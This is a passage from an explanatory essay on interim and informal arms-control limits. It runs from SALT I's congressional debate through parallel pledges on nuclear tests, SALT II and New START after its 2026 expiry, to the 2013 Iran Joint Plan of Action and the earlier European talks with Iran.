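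Soviet missile deployments soon showed that Jackson had the better argument about technology. But Muskie had identified a drawback of the amendment. American negotiators now had to persuade the Soviet government to accept equal numbers just after it had won higher ones, and they had few unfinished launchers to trade for reductions.

The Nixon administration supported the amendment but declined to endorse Jackson's interpretation of it. On 9 August the White House press secretary said that whether to count forces in Europe was a matter for negotiation. John Pastore, a Rhode Island Democrat who supported both the agreement and the amendment, thought the administration backed the amendment because officials knew they had "picked up the short end of the stick" and did not want to admit it.

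The amendment only urged and requested the president to act, so it did not legally bind him, but it had political influence. In *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon argues that Jackson wrote a demand that few senators could oppose and so became the judge of whether later presidents had met it. In 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed to aim for equal overall ceilings in the next treaty.

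The rest of the resolution was less contentious. It opened by endorsing parts of a US–Soviet declaration of 29 May 1972 on avoiding military confrontation (U.S. Congress, 1972). But the episode shows that when an interim agreement needs legislative approval, legislators who dislike the compromise can vote for it and attach their objections to its successor. This makes the interim agreement easier to pass and the permanent one harder to negotiate.

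### Launchers held level while warheads multiplied

Both countries kept to the terms of the freeze. The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and 656 submarine launchers from 1967 until after the agreement expired. The Soviet Union finished the silos it was already building and then stopped increasing its total of land-based launchers, which had been growing by about 200 a year.

The missiles inside those launchers became much more powerful. A converted Poseidon submarine still had 16 launchers, but each missile carried about ten warheads that could strike separate targets, so the submarine could carry about 160 warheads without breaching the freeze. The American programme covered 31 submarines and 550 Minuteman silos, with three warheads on each Minuteman III. The new missiles in these 1,046 launchers could carry about 6,600 warheads in total, while the missiles they replaced could strike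 at most 1,046 separate targets. Some conversions came before the agreement, and none of its terms slowed the rest.

The Soviet Union followed quickly, and in 1974 it began deploying a new generation of ICBMs. Three of the four types carried MIRVs, according to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), a critical review by a conservative American research institute. It quotes Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird telling senators in 1972 that the agreements had "applied brakes" to the momentum of Soviet missile deployments. The agreement restrained the building of new silos but did little to limit what the Soviet Union put in existing ones. Nixon reported after the Moscow meeting that Brezhnev had been frank about his intention to go ahead in every category the agreement did not limit.

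The omission of MIRVs was deliberate. Some American officials and outside experts had wanted to ban their testing and deployment, but Nixon and Kissinger rejected the idea while the United States was ahead. Jackson gave another reason for leaving warheads out, that the United States could not tell how many a Soviet missile carried. This objection was stronger against a cap on deployed warheads than against a ban on flight tests, since each side could observe many of the other's tests. If both governments had stopped testing before the Soviet Union mastered MIRVs, the Soviet missiles of 1974 might have carried single warheads. But the United States would also have had to give up its lead, and neither government was willing to give up what it was best placed to build.

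The negotiations may have sped up some weapons programmes. Alan Cranston, a Democratic senator from California, told the Senate that both countries had rushed work to get ahead of any standstill and had funded new weapons as "bargaining chips". He gave no figures, and both countries had other reasons to modernize. Such a rush is plausible, though, because under a freeze at existing levels, a country that builds more before the cut-off date can keep more.

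### The dispute over heavy missiles

The limit on heavy missiles shows how much a freeze depends on its definitions. American negotiators wanted to define heavy ICBMs by volume. The Soviet delegation refused, saying that both sides knew the difference between light and heavy. On the day of signing, the Americans stated their own definition, under which any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light ICBM, the Soviet SS-11, would be heavy.

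In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing the SS-11 with the SS-19, which was more than 60 percent larger in volume. The Heritage Foundation's review treats this as a violation of the spirit of SALT I. It hardly violated the text, since the Soviet Union had refused to accept the American definition of a heavy missile before signing.

The limit on silo size was easy to check by satellite, but it was a poor substitute for a limit on the missiles themselves. If a silo can grow by 15 percent in both width and depth, its volume can rise by about half, and engineers can also design a missile that fills more of the available space.

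### The argument over unequal ceilings

Ernest Hollings, a Democrat from South Carolina, made the fullest case against the agreement on the day of the Senate vote. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 ICBM launchers and the United States 1,054. It allowed the Soviet Union 950 submarine launchers and 62 submarines, compared with 710 and 44 for the United States. The Soviet Union could also have 313 heavy ICBMs, and the United States none. Hollings calculated that this gave the Soviet Union a fourfold advantage in throw-weight. Once it had MIRVs, it could put far more warheads on each missile than the United States could.

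Hollings also objected that the administration defended these numbers by pointing to American bombers, warheads and bases in Europe, none of which the agreement covered. The Soviet Union was therefore free to catch up in all of them, while the agreement held the United States to fewer missiles. This would have been a serious flaw in a permanent treaty, but it mattered less in a five-year agreement because the American advantages were likely to last for most of that time.

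Supporters replied that the ceilings reflected an existing gap that the United States had no plans to close. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, defended the deal on the ground that the country "had no ongoing program but MIRV" in offensive missiles. It did not intend to build more land-based missiles, and its next submarine missile was not due until the 1980s. The freeze therefore did not stop anything the United States was building, while the Soviet Union was still expanding.

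Pastore told the Senate that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had accepted 62 Soviet submarines because they thought the Soviet Union would otherwise have 99 or 100 within five years. By the same reasoning, the Soviet Union would have added another 1,000 ICBMs if it had kept adding 200 a year for five years. These projections are uncertain because the Soviet buildup might have slowed for economic or military reasons, and officials who wanted the agreement approved had an interest in high estimates. But the projection of 99 submarines could have been considerably too high and still have exceeded 62.

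The Soviet delegation thought its advantage in the submarine limits only partly made up for American bases abroad and the missile submarines of Britain and France. It declared that the United States and its allies could together have up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers, and that if the allies built more, the Soviet Union could add the same number. The Americans rejected this claim twice. Even between two states, a fair limit was hard to define when one had nuclear-armed allies outside the agreement.

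The defenders' case was persuasive for the five years the agreement was meant to last, but it depended partly on spending that Congress and later presidents still had to approve. Laird had promised an adequate deterrent if Congress funded several new weapons, including the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and a system to protect missile silos. According to the Heritage Foundation's review, only Trident was still viable when the agreement expired. President Carter had cancelled the B-1 in 1977.

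### Five years without a successor

Negotiations on SALT II, the permanent replacement, began in November 1972. The two governments soon agreed on basic principles, but the speaker at a 1973 White House briefing on them said that a permanent agreement posed more complicated problems (archived by CVCE, 2003). The negotiators had to settle questions the freeze had postponed, including the balance between Soviet numbers and American technology, while both sides were deploying new missiles.

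The deadline turned out to be weak. The duty to continue "active negotiations" did not oblige either government to reach an agreement, and the American threat to leave the ABM Treaty was only a unilateral statement. Withdrawing would have ended the more successful half of SALT I over delays in the other half. The United States stayed in the treaty until 2002, when it withdrew for other reasons.

The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977. SALT II was still unfinished, and both governments had announced in September that they would keep to its limits while the talks continued.

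## Limits kept by parallel statements without a treaty in force

In September 1977, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance declared that the United States intended to do nothing inconsistent with the expiring Interim Agreement, provided that the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. Within days, the Soviet government published a statement in almost the same words. The two governments signed nothing, Congress did not vote, and neither statement had an end date or an exit clause. The launcher limits lasted more than eight years in this form, longer than the agreement had been in force.

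Parallel statements usually take their content from an expired or unratified treaty, so the governments do not have to negotiate new numbers. Each side then watches the other with its own satellites, seismometers and spies. A government that thinks the other has gone over the limit, or that simply changes its mind, can stop observing it at once, without giving notice or breaking a legal obligation. Each government keeps to the limit because it expects that its rival would otherwise abandon it too.

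| Limit | Observed | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear tests | November 1958 to August 1961 | Seismic stations and air sampling | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| 150 kilotons per underground test (Threshold Test Ban Treaty) | March 1976 to December 1990 | Seismic readings | The treaty entered into force |
| SALT I's launcher ceilings | October 1977 to May 1986 | Satellites | The United States renounced them |
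| SALT II's ceilings on launchers and bombers | June 1979 to November 1986 | Satellites and monitoring of missile tests | The United States exceeded them |
| New START's central limits | Since February 2026, by Russian pledge | Satellites and other intelligence | No American pledge matches Russia's |

### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. Both had tests scheduled and went ahead with them. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks on a test ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, and Britain made a similar offer. All three countries then hurried to test before that date. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November, after the talks had opened. Eisenhower said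 this released the United States from its promise, but none of the three tested a weapon again for almost three years.

The governments observing the nuclear test moratorium had never defined what counted as a test. During the moratorium, scientists at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos secretly ran a few dozen experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, on the view that these were not tests. France was not part of the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

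Eisenhower weakened the American commitment in December 1959, when he announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing and promised only to give public notice first. The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out dozens of tests in the next two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. A series that large takes months to prepare, so the preparations must have begun during the moratorium.

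After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, the United States carried out an underground test within two weeks, but it did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962 because its test organisation had declined. A promise that either side can end without notice favours the side better prepared to resume the activity. In response, the American government set up a standing programme in 1963 to keep its test sites and crews ready.

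President Kennedy tried the same method in June 1963, when he promised to hold no atmospheric nuclear tests as long as other states held none. The promise had to last only four months, until the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took effect in October. It is perhaps the clearest success of this kind, though the period was too short to show much.

### The 150-kiloton cap

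Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, from 31 March 1976. President Ford sent it to the Senate in the summer of 1976 with a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, but the Senate did not approve either until 1990. Both governments said they would respect the cap in the meantime.

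The data exchange that would have made the cap checkable did not take place, because it was due only when the two governments exchanged ratifications. Each was then to give the other geological data on its test sites and the yields of some past explosions. Without this information, American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from distant seismic readings, using formulas based largely on their own tests in Nevada. The hard rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves much more efficiently than the rock at the Nevada site.

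The size of the error depends on a logarithm. Roughly, the seismic magnitude *m* of an explosion with a yield of *Y* kilotons is

*m* = *a* + 0.8 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *a* depends on the rock. If *a* is 0.4 higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada and an analyst ignores the difference, the estimated yield will be too high by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of nearly 500. American analysts did correct for the difference, but for years they disagreed about how large the correction should be.

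In December 1985 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the cap. Reagan kept the finding in early 1987, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, but acknowledged that the government was still reviewing its methods of estimating yields. A year later Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with observance of the cap.

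The two governments dealt with the problem in 1988 by letting each other's scientists measure one explosion at each test site from close range. They signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, the Senate consented unanimously that September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. Both countries seem to have kept to the cap throughout, but for much of that time the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking it and had no way to check whether it had.

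### SALT II, signed and never ratified

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total, each side could have at most 1,320 launchers of multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with cruise missiles combined. No more than 1,200 of these could be launchers of multiple-warhead ballistic missiles, and no more than 820 of those launchers could be land-based. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. He and Brezhnev still each promised to keep to it if the other did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

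Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but in 1982 he undertook not to "undercut" either it or the expired SALT I agreement, as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. "Undercut" was a looser word than "comply", and Reagan later denied that he had been complying. The policy still limited US forces. In 1985, when a new Trident submarine was about to take the United States over the ceiling of 1,200, Reagan had an older missile submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, dismantled to make room.

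The Soviet Union also stayed under the lower ceilings. It removed missile tubes from older submarines as new ones entered service. Even when he abandoned the limits, Reagan put Soviet forces "within a few launchers" of the ceilings of 820 and 1,200 (Reagan Library, 1986), as one would expect if the Soviet government was building up to the limits and stopping there. But neither agreement capped the total number of warheads, and by Reagan's figures the number on Soviet ballistic missiles rose from about 7,000 in 1979 to more than 9,000 in 1986.

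Under the parallel statements, SALT II's caps held better than its reductions. The Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers when Brezhnev signed, so the treaty would have required it to scrap about 250 of them by the end of 1981. It never did, and the United States could hardly demand it without ratifying the treaty. The United States insisted only that Soviet forces not grow beyond 2,504, so the parallel statements in effect replaced the required reduction with a freeze.

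The two sides also argued over what the text permitted. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based missile. The United States regarded the Soviet SS-25 as a second new type, while the Soviet Union called it a modernized version of an old missile, the SS-13. Reagan also complained that the Soviet Union encoded nearly all the radio data from its missile tests, which American analysts needed to judge such questions. The treaty would have required both governments to regularly update an agreed database of their forces, but that duty never took effect.

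The ABM Treaty was still in force, so American and Soviet officials could keep using the Standing Consultative Commission it had created to discuss limits that had no legal force. The Commission could not settle the dispute over the SS-25, but ratifying SALT II would probably not have changed that.

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that American forces would no longer follow SALT standards. The United States technically stayed within SALT II for six more months because it was retiring two old submarines anyway, and Reagan invited the Soviet Union to use the time to change course. At a special session of the commission in July, held at Soviet request, the United States offered a new informal limit under which it would deploy no more launchers and bombers, and no more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegation turned it down. On 28 November the Air Force deployed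 its 131st bomber with cruise missiles, which put the United States over the ceiling of 1,320, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*.

Reagan gave Soviet violations as the main reason. I would not take this entirely at face value, and his own statement suggests another.

SALT II's ceilings left the United States ample room in 1979, when it had 550 land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, against a limit of 820, and no plans for more. By 1986 new submarines and bombers had used up the room under the ceilings, and every further deployment meant scrapping something else. The United States stopped observing the limits at about the time they began to constrain its forces.

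The Soviet government announced in December 1986 that it would stay within the limits for the time being. Senator John Chafee, a Republican, had warned that Reagan had given Moscow an excuse to resume an arms race it was in a position to win in the short run, the Los Angeles Times reported in *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. No such race followed, and the two countries signed the START treaty in 1991.

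### New START after February 2026

New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and Presidents Biden and Putin used it in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. After the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the limits could continue without a new agreement only if each government declared that it would keep to them.

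| Date | Event | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Putin offers to keep the central limits for a year after expiry if the United States does too | A public offer from one side |
| 5 October 2025 | Trump tells a reporter the offer "sounds like a good idea to me" | A remark, with no formal reply after it |
| 4–5 February 2026 | American envoys discuss New START with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi | Anonymous sources describe a six-month understanding |
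| 5 February 2026 | The treaty expires, and Trump calls for a new one instead of an extension | A public rejection of extending the treaty |
| 11 February 2026 | Lavrov says Russia will respect the limits as long as the United States does | A public, conditional pledge from one side |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promise a dialogue on nuclear risks | A joint statement with no limits in it |

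Accounts differ on what the Abu Dhabi talks produced. Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, had gone there to negotiate over Ukraine. According to Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration*, one source understood that both sides would observe the treaty's terms for at least six months while they negotiated a new one. An American official spoke of agreeing "to operate in good faith". But two of the sources said that both presidents still had to approve the draft, and another confirmed the talks but not a deal. The White House press secretary said she knew of no agreement.

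The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed only that both sides would take "responsible positions" and saw a need to start talks soon. Isachenkov (2026) reported in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* that Peskov, when asked about an informal extension, said it was hard to imagine one in this field. So there was a conversation, and possibly a draft, but neither president publicly endorsed a six-month deal.

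Trump's position shifted after his friendly remark in October. In January he told The New York Times that "if it expires, it expires", which Kimball (2026), in *Trump on New START*, took as a sign that the offer would lapse. On 5 February he called the treaty badly negotiated and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized" one. Sasipornkarn (2026), in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*, described this as a rejection of Putin's offer. Read narrowly, Trump's statement rejected only an extension of the treaty, which was legally impossible anyway, and did not settle whether American forces would stay under the caps. An American official told Axios that they would. No one in the administration promised this publicly, and the next day the State Department's Thomas DiNanno pointed out that the United States had warheads in reserve that it could deploy if the president ordered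 it.

Lavrov's pledge also gave no end date, unlike the offer it was based on. Putin had proposed keeping the limits for one year, until February 2027. Lavrov told parliament that the moratorium would last as long as the United States stayed within the limits.

Little has happened since. Six months after the treaty expired, a source told Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. At the Shenzhen summit in November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated the January 2022 statement by all five recognized nuclear powers that a nuclear war must never be fought. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the leaders' statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. Putin said it would not force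 anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks with the United States, with or without China, Kommersant reported. As of December 2026, the central limits therefore depend on American restraint, which Washington has not committed to, and on a Russian promise that is conditional on American behaviour.

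### What the numbers lose

A government that promises to keep to a treaty's central limits does not commit itself to the rest of the treaty. Putin's offer did not cover New START's inspections, data exchanges, displays of new weapons, consultative commission or ban on interfering with satellites. The 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches still applies because it is a separate agreement.

New START's last years were an early example of limits without inspections, which stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, the State Department detected no Russian breakout from the caps, but in three consecutive reports it could not confirm that Russia was under the warhead limit. A cap on launchers, as in SALT I, is much easier to verify without inspections, because satellites can count launchers.

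When New START expired, its agreed definitions lapsed too. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis argues in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) that without them each government can decide for itself what counts as a deployed weapon. To meet the treaty's limits, the US Navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines, and Lewis believes it could reverse the change fairly easily. That would add 56 launchers across fourteen submarines, and Russia might not notice for some time. Liang reported that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told senators that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster.

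The numbers are still useful despite these losses. Military planners on both sides have an approximate figure to plan against, and a large buildup would still be detected. But a small excess, or a false accusation of one, is much harder to resolve, and the dispute over Soviet test yields shows how long such an accusation can last.

### May a president keep to a limit Congress has not approved?

The 1961 arms control law requires a treaty or authority from Congress for any binding and significant limit on American forces. In 1972, Congress approved the SALT I limits for only five years. When the Carter administration announced in 1977 that it would keep observing them, some senators objected that this extended the agreement without a vote. The administration replied that it had only declared a policy, which did not "obligate" the country within the meaning of the law.

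The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) lists four factors for deciding whether an international promise is binding: the intention to be legally bound, the significance of the subject, the precision of the terms, and the form of the agreement. Parallel statements on missile limits concern a plainly significant subject, and their terms are precise because they use a treaty's numbers. Their form is weak evidence either way, since even an oral agreement can bind. The remaining factor is intention, and in 1977 the administration took care to deny any intention to be bound.

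A unilateral statement can be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly declaring that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although no other state had given anything in return. A president who wants to avoid the 1961 law therefore has to make clear that the promise is a policy that can change.

Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* objected in 1985 that the United States was obeying SALT II as if it were law. The country had given up the submarine *Sam Rayburn* whether or not the limit was legally binding, and the Senate had never consented to the treaty. The executive had the better legal case, because a president can retire an old submarine without making any promise to Moscow, and Reagan's reversal in 1986 showed that the policy was not binding. The political complaint is harder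 to answer, because senators who would have voted against SALT II never got the chance.

In 1986 the two sides switched positions, and members of Congress wanted the president to keep to the limits. The House voted that August to deny money for weapons above them, but its negotiators dropped the provision in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. After the 131st bomber put the United States over the ceiling, fifteen senators from both parties wrote to Reagan urging him to keep observing the limits, and Senator Dale Bumpers predicted that Congress would pass a law forcing the administration to scrap another weapon to get back under the ceiling. Control of money gives Congress a clumsy way to enforce a promise that the president made alone.

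The same law shaped the talks in Abu Dhabi. An American official told Axios that any arrangement would have to be a "handshake" because the law did not permit another extension. The 2021 extension needed no new vote because the Senate had approved that option as part of New START. A second extension would have been a new commitment, and the Congressional Research Service study describes the Senate's role in extending treaties as fairly well established. In 2026 Democrats in both houses introduced resolutions calling on the president to pursue a follow-on agreement with Russia and not to enlarge the deployed arsenal in the meantime.

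## Negotiated freezes with Iran and North Korea

Parallel limits suit rivals with similar weapons, because each side can accept the same restriction. Iran and North Korea had no arsenals comparable to those of the governments that wanted to stop their nuclear programs, so those governments gave them fuel, money or sanctions relief in exchange for a freeze.

In such a freeze, one state stops an activity but keeps the equipment, while the other provides benefits in instalments or suspends a penalty without repealing it. If the talks fail, each can return to roughly its earlier position. The return is never exact, because idle machines can restart within weeks, but a state cannot recover money that the other has spent. Much of the bargaining is therefore about amounts and who moves first.

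### The Joint Plan of Action

By late 2013 Iran was running about 10,000 centrifuges and had installed some 9,000 more. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors use uranium enriched to as much as 5 percent uranium-235, and bombs use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. Iran was also enriching uranium to 20 percent, which it said it needed to fuel a research reactor in Tehran.

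The gap between 20 and 90 percent looks large, but most of the effort comes earlier. Engineers measure it in separative work. Making *P* kilograms of product from *F* kilograms of feed, with *W* kilograms of waste, takes

work = *P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*), with V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)),

where *p*, *f* and *w* are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The table applies this to 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. It assumes 10,000 basic centrifuges that each do 0.9 units of work a year.

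| Starting material | Work needed | Time with 10,000 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7 percent) | 4,820 units | 28 weeks |
| 5 percent uranium | 1,080 units | 6 weeks |
| 20 percent uranium | 390 units | 2 weeks |

(The waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the first row and the same share as natural uranium in the others.) The actual times would have been longer, because Iran would first have had to rearrange its centrifuges. American officials spoke of two to three months. The stock of 20 percent uranium, about 200 kilograms in gas form, was still the shortest route to a bomb, and the negotiators dealt with it first.

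Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed to the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) in Geneva on 24 November 2013. Iran accepted the following limits for six months.

| Subject | What Iran would stop or give up | What Iran could keep doing |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Any enrichment above 5 percent | Enrichment up to 5 percent |
| 20 percent stockpile | Half diluted to 5 percent or less, half turned into oxide for reactor fuel | Hold the oxide, but build no line to turn it back into gas |
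| 5 percent stockpile | Newly enriched gas turned into oxide, once a conversion line was ready | Hold the gas it already had |
| Centrifuges | Installing more, or feeding gas into the idle ones | Replace broken machines with the same type, and continue existing research |
| Arak heavy-water reactor | Starting it, fuelling it, making more fuel or installing the remaining components | Other building work on the site |
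| New facilities | New enrichment sites, and any plant for extracting plutonium | Nothing |

Arak was on the list because a reactor of its type, once running, could have produced enough plutonium for a bomb or two each year. Bombing a reactor is also much harder after it starts, since the attack would spread radioactive material. The six powers therefore needed work on Arak to stop before the reactor was fueled.

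Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, gained daily access to the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants, which they had previously visited every week or two. They could also visit uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuges. Access to the workshops mattered because inspectors could not detect centrifuges hidden elsewhere by counting those at Natanz. The agency doubled the number of inspectors it assigned to Iran, according to The Iran Primer's *Day 1 of Nuke Deal* (2014), and reported on compliance every month.

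In return, the United States and the European Union suspended sanctions on Iran's petrochemical exports and its trade in gold, and the United States also suspended those on its car industry. Both licensed spare parts for civil aircraft. Iran's remaining oil customers could keep buying the same amounts. The largest item was the release of $4.2 billion of Iran's oil revenue frozen in foreign banks, and The Jerusalem Post put the whole package at $6–7 billion. The main oil and banking sanctions remained, so Iran still could not use most of its roughly $100 billion in foreign reserves or recover its lost oil sales.

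The two sides spent seven weeks settling the order of nuclear limits and sanctions relief. Belfer Center's *All in the timing* (2014) identified this as the central problem, since Iran wanted the money early. The negotiators reached a solution on 12 January 2014. Under it, the IAEA reported on the morning of 20 January that Iran had taken its first steps, and the American and European suspensions of sanctions began the same day (Iran Watch's *Implementation of the Joint Plan of Action*, 2014). Iran then received the $4.2 billion in eight instalments over six months, two of which depended on progress in diluting the 20 percent uranium. If Iran had stopped halfway, it would not have received about half the money.

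None of this needed a vote. The text described the steps on both sides as "voluntary measures", which made them political commitments, and American sanctions laws already let the president waive many penalties for a few months at a time. But a president cannot promise that Congress will hold off on new nuclear sanctions, so the United States made that promise only for its administration. Within weeks, in December 2013, Senators Robert Menendez and Mark Kirk introduced a bill to impose new sanctions if the talks failed, and more than half the Senate eventually sponsored it. President Obama threatened a veto, and the bill never reached a vote.

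### Three extensions and a final deal

The first term ended on 20 July 2014 without a final agreement. By then Iran had diluted or converted all its uranium gas enriched to 20 percent. The US government judged that Iran had carried out its commitments and said the IAEA agreed, according to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014). The parties extended the plan to 24 November 2014, with another $2.8 billion for Iran, and then to 30 June 2015, at $700 million a month. They needed a third extension, of about two weeks, before they announced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Vienna on 14 July 2015.

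During the extensions, in the autumn of 2014, Iran fed uranium gas into a single advanced centrifuge that it had not used this way before. The plan let Iran continue its "current" research, a word that Iran and the United States could read differently. The inspectors reported the feeding, the Americans objected, and Iran stopped. Because inspectors were on site and the parties had a joint commission, the parties could deal with the disagreement while it still involved only one machine.

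The final deal went much further than the freeze. Iran agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium from about ten tonnes to 300 kilograms, cut its operating centrifuges at Natanz to 5,060, and limit enrichment to 3.67 percent. Some limits would last ten years and others fifteen. In May 2015 Congress had passed a law, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate, that let it review the agreement before Obama could lift sanctions. In September, opponents of the deal failed to get the 60 Senate votes they needed to bring a resolution of disapproval to a vote.

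The interim limits stayed in place throughout this review and while Iran dismantled equipment, until the final deal took effect on 16 January 2016. The parties had hoped to begin carrying out a final deal within a year of signing the Joint Plan, but it took them 26 months.

### Why negotiators choose short and informal terms

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon (1998) split cooperation into two stages. Governments first bargain over which of several possible deals to make, and then each must find it worthwhile to keep the deal. If they care a lot about the future, the deal is easier to keep, because a government that cheats loses years of benefits. But it is also harder to reach, because each side will live with the terms for years and so has a reason to hold out for better ones.

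A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the better terms are worth *d* a year to a government, the deal lasts *T* years, and the government values each year at a fraction δ of the one before. Another year of deadlock costs it *c*, and there is a probability *p* that the other side gives way in that year. Holding out pays if

*p* · *d* · (1 − δ^*T*) / (1 − δ) > *c*.

Suppose *d* is 10, *c* is 20 and δ is 0.95. For a one-year deal, the better terms are worth 10, so holding out is not worthwhile even if the other side is certain to concede. For a twenty-year deal, they are worth about 128, and holding out is worthwhile if the chance of a concession is above 16 percent. For a deal with no end date, that threshold falls to 10 percent.

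This is a good reason to begin with a six-month term. It also implies that the hard bargaining will move to the final deal, as happened with Iran. But a short term makes cheating more tempting at the second stage, because a government near the end of a deal has little left to lose. The Joint Plan reduced this problem because the parties could renew it, and complying in the first term brought further payments in the next.

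Barbara Koremenos instead explains short terms by uncertainty. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), she modelled governments that want to cooperate but do not know how the gains will be divided once an agreement is running. They can sign for a limited period, see what happens, and renegotiate, which is worthwhile when the uncertainty is large compared with the burden of renegotiating. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she tested the idea on a random sample of registered treaties and found that governments facing more uncertainty were more likely to set an end date.

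In the Iranian case the uncertainty was largely about the other side. The six powers did not know whether Iran would let inspectors in every day, and Iran did not know whether banks that feared American penalties would really transfer its money. Each learned something useful in the first six months. (Some of the banking problems were slow to go away, and Iran complained about them again after 2016.)

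Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) gives four reasons for avoiding a treaty: governments may want to act quickly, escape ratification, keep the terms easy to change, or avoid a formal and visible pledge. Informal promises are less credible, because a government that breaks one damages its reputation less. The first three reasons fit the Joint Plan well, but the fourth fits badly, since the parties published the text and the IAEA circulated it to its members as an official document. A government can therefore reach an informal agreement quickly and still make it public, at least where it wants the public to know what the other side has promised.

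### The European talks, 2003 to 2006

Iran had already tried a freeze ten years earlier. After an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002, the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany flew to Tehran, where Iran promised on 21 October 2003 to suspend enrichment. The promise did not define enrichment. Iran stopped feeding gas into its centrifuges but kept making parts for them, and the two sides argued about this for a year.

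Iran and the Europeans settled the definition of the suspension in the Paris Agreement of November 2004. Under it, the suspension also covered making, importing, assembling and testing centrifuges, and converting uranium into gas. The IAEA sealed the equipment. The Europeans recognised that the suspension was voluntary and created no legal obligation. It would last "while negotiations proceed" on long-term arrangements. In return, Iran got trade talks and support for its application to join the World Trade Organization, with more to come in the final deal.

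The two sides never reached that deal. In March 2005 Iran proposed to restart enrichment in phases, with about 3,000 centrifuges in an early phase. The Europeans wanted it to give up enrichment altogether and offered help with civil nuclear power in return. They presented their full proposal on 5 August 2005, and Iran rejected it. Within days, just after President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad took office, Iran resumed converting uranium at Isfahan. It broke the seals at Natanz in January 2006. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council the next month.

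Each side could claim that the other had misused the time. Hassan Rouhani, who led the Iranian team until 2005 and was president when Iran signed the Joint Plan, told Iranian officials that the calm during the talks had let Iran finish its plant at Isfahan. The suspension in force at the time covered enrichment, which the plant did not do. The Europeans already had the suspension they wanted and let the talks run on for months without making a serious offer.

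### The Additional Protocol in Iran

The European talks also led Iran to apply the Additional Protocol for the first time. Under its ordinary agreement with the IAEA, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the declared sites. The Additional Protocol, which the agency drew up in 1997 after missing Iraq's secret weapons programme, lets inspectors visit undeclared places, sometimes at a few hours' notice. It is a treaty between the state and the agency.

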